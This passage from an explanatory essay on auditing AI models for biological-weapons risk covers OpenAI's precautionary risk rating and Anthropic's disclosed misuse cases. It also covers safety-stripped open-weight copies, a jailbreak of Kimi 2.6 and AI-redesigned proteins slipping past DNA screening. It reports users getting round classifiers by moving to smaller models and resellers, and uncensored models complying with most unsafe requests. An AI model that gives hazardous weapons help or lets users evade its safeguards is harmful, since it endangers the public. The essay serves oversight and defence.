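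The rating determines which safeguards OpenAI requires. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning version that rating as a precaution, though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. If later tests had shown that the model couldn't do this, lowering the rating would have been reasonable.

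But The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, and that executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often because they feared blocking health researchers. Over-refusal is a real problem, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, but it is a reason to adjust the filters and is irrelevant to how capable the model is. OpenAI could settle much of the matter by publishing the date of the change and the evidence for it. ConductAtlas found that a stored copy of OpenAI's page from September 2026 still carried the precautionary wording, but companies seldom rewrite old system cards, so outsiders can learn very little from this.

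OpenAI broke no US law by not reporting the users. CybersecAsia notes that no federal statute requires such reports. A bill introduced in June 2026, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days. Until a similar law passes, each company decides what counts as a credible threat, and an auditor should ask to see the written criteria. Reporting everyone who asks about a poison would overwhelm the police with reports about harmless people, such as novelists and worried parents, but failing to report someone who received accurate weapons instructions is much harder to defend.

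### What Anthropic found on its own service

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". These cases are better documented than the Journal's because Anthropic described them itself, but outsiders have only the company's account.

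| Subject of the work | What Claude did | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Refused to help with a grant application for making the virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked those requests |
| Avian influenza | Helped plan studies, analyse data and edit text over several weeks | Kept the work off the stronger models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Let it through |
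| Venoms | Helped build a catalogue of toxins and a system for designing new ones | Mostly let it through |
| Toxins | Helped redesign them and write progress reports | Mostly let it through |

The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they meant harm. All five projects had possible medical or scientific uses. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so nobody outside the company can check its judgment that the work was worrying. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* repeats the company's caveats and relies on its account.

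The influenza case is the most relevant to smaller versions. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5, the small model that Anthropic had cleared for lighter protections in 2025. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with the two models over several weeks. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. Haiku 4.5's test scores make that plausible, but Anthropic is evaluating its own decision to allow lighter protections.

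Anthropic had cleared Haiku 4.5 with novices in mind, but this user was a trained researcher who probably had access to the virus. A model too weak to make a novice dangerous can still save an expert time. An auditor who finds experts among the real users should then test whether the model saves them time.

Suspending accounts worked only briefly in the chikungunya case. The request came through a reseller platform that served dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the linked accounts in May 2026, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator was back within days. The platform then sent biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, so Claude's refusals may mostly have meant that another model helped instead.

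The last three cases fall outside what the classifiers were built to stop. Anthropic designed them to keep novices away from known weapons of mass casualty, but the venom and toxin work involved new molecules with plausible medical uses. The company concludes that it can safely offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to vetted users. This is probably right for expert work, though it also suits Anthropic commercially, since only a company that hosts its models can vet their users.

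Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Finding these cases required records of what users had typed.

Monitoring for dangerous questions would miss people who copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic says operators affiliated with Alibaba collected more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 and used transcripts from them to train Qwen models. In Anthropic's research, a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological abilities even when the exchanges contained little biology. Anthropic competes with Alibaba and published no data that outsiders could use to check this. Still, a developer that keeps its weights private should watch for bulk copying of its model's answers as well as for questions about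 pathogens.

### Once the weights are public

None of these measures works on a copy on someone else's computer. Anthropic's disclosure describes an example from outside biology, in which a consultant had used Claude to write software for a surveillance system run by Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which ended the design work, but the ban had no effect on the finished system because it ran on local models.

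Reporting a flaw also achieves less with open-weight models. The security company Mindgard found a way around the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, one of Moonshot's open-weight models, and told Moonshot, but had received no reply when CBS News published its story. Even a prompt fix would have protected only Moonshot's own service and future downloads, not the copies people already had.

Researchers can at least count the modified copies that people share openly. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Bahrad Sokhansanj (2025) studied 8,608 repositories of open-weight models whose publishers had altered their safety behaviour. The 20 representative models he tested complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as readily as ones with 70 billion, so a smaller size did not guarantee safer behaviour.

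A repository count is a rough measure. One altered model may appear in a dozen repackaged forms, private copies aren't counted, and a download may come from an automated program. It is more useful for an auditor to know how soon the first modified copy of a new release appears, how much of the original's ability it keeps, and whether anyone has trained it further on biology.

Developers can ask hosting sites to remove the most dangerous copies, or to make people identify themselves before downloading them. In Sokhansanj's data, the top 5% of publishers accounted for more than 60% of downloads, so action against a few accounts could affect most casual users for a while. It wouldn't stop anyone who already had a copy or knew another site. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) includes distributors among those whose mistakes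 could contribute to an attack. That seems fair, because after a public release the hosting site has more control over the model's spread than the developer.

### Barriers outside the model

An attacker with good instructions still needs materials. RAND researchers propose four defences: limiting access to information, limiting access to materials, detecting misuse early, and responding rapidly, which includes tracing who was responsible. Only the first depends much on the model. Steph Guerra of RAND thinks model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but wouldn't slow a sophisticated state, though the prospect of early detection and exposure might deter one.

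Screening DNA orders is the most concrete of these barriers. A supplier compares each ordered sequence with a database of dangerous ones, and checks the customer if it finds a match. If screening is voluntary, a buyer can turn to a supplier that screens less carefully or not at all. CybersecAsia reports that AI industry leaders have asked Congress to make screening mandatory for suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA.

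AI can weaken this barrier too. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that screening software missed some toxins and viral proteins that AI tools had redesigned to have unfamiliar sequences. After updates, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team never made the proteins, so it couldn't confirm which ones would have been dangerous.

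Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who has advised OpenAI and Anthropic, gave an earlier warning in a 2023 demonstration for the White House. He asked ChatGPT for help assembling a pathogen and had a colleague bring the unassembled components to a meeting in test tubes, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. This suggests the components were not hard to get, at least for an established scientist, but it doesn't show that a novice could have bought or assembled them.

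Before publishing weights, a developer can tell DNA suppliers and public health agencies what the model does well and give them time to test their defences against it.

### Findings that should reopen a release decision

The developer should write these down before release and name who will act on them.

- **A confirmed hazardous answer to a real user.** One is enough if the audit had reported none in that topic. Check which model wrote it and which filter missed it.
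- **A jailbreak that works across several topics**, whoever reports it. Test it on every model that users can still reach, including the old ones.
- **Users unlike the assumed attacker**, such as experts where the audit assumed novices.
- **A change to the model, its filters, its tools or the route to it.** A new fallback arrangement counts, and so does a new cloud partner that keeps no records.
- **A changed risk rating, up or down.** If it goes down, publish the reason before removing any safeguard.
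- **A modified copy that beats the audit's worst-case score**, or a much cheaper way to make one.
- **New evidence of uplift**, especially a laboratory trial in which novices with a comparable model clearly do better than those without.
- **The failure of an outside barrier that the decision relied on**, such as a gap in DNA screening.

For a hosted model, the developer can respond to any of these by tightening the filter, narrowing access or withdrawing the model. For an open-weight model, the developer can stop distributing the weights, hold back the next version and warn the people who run the outside defences.
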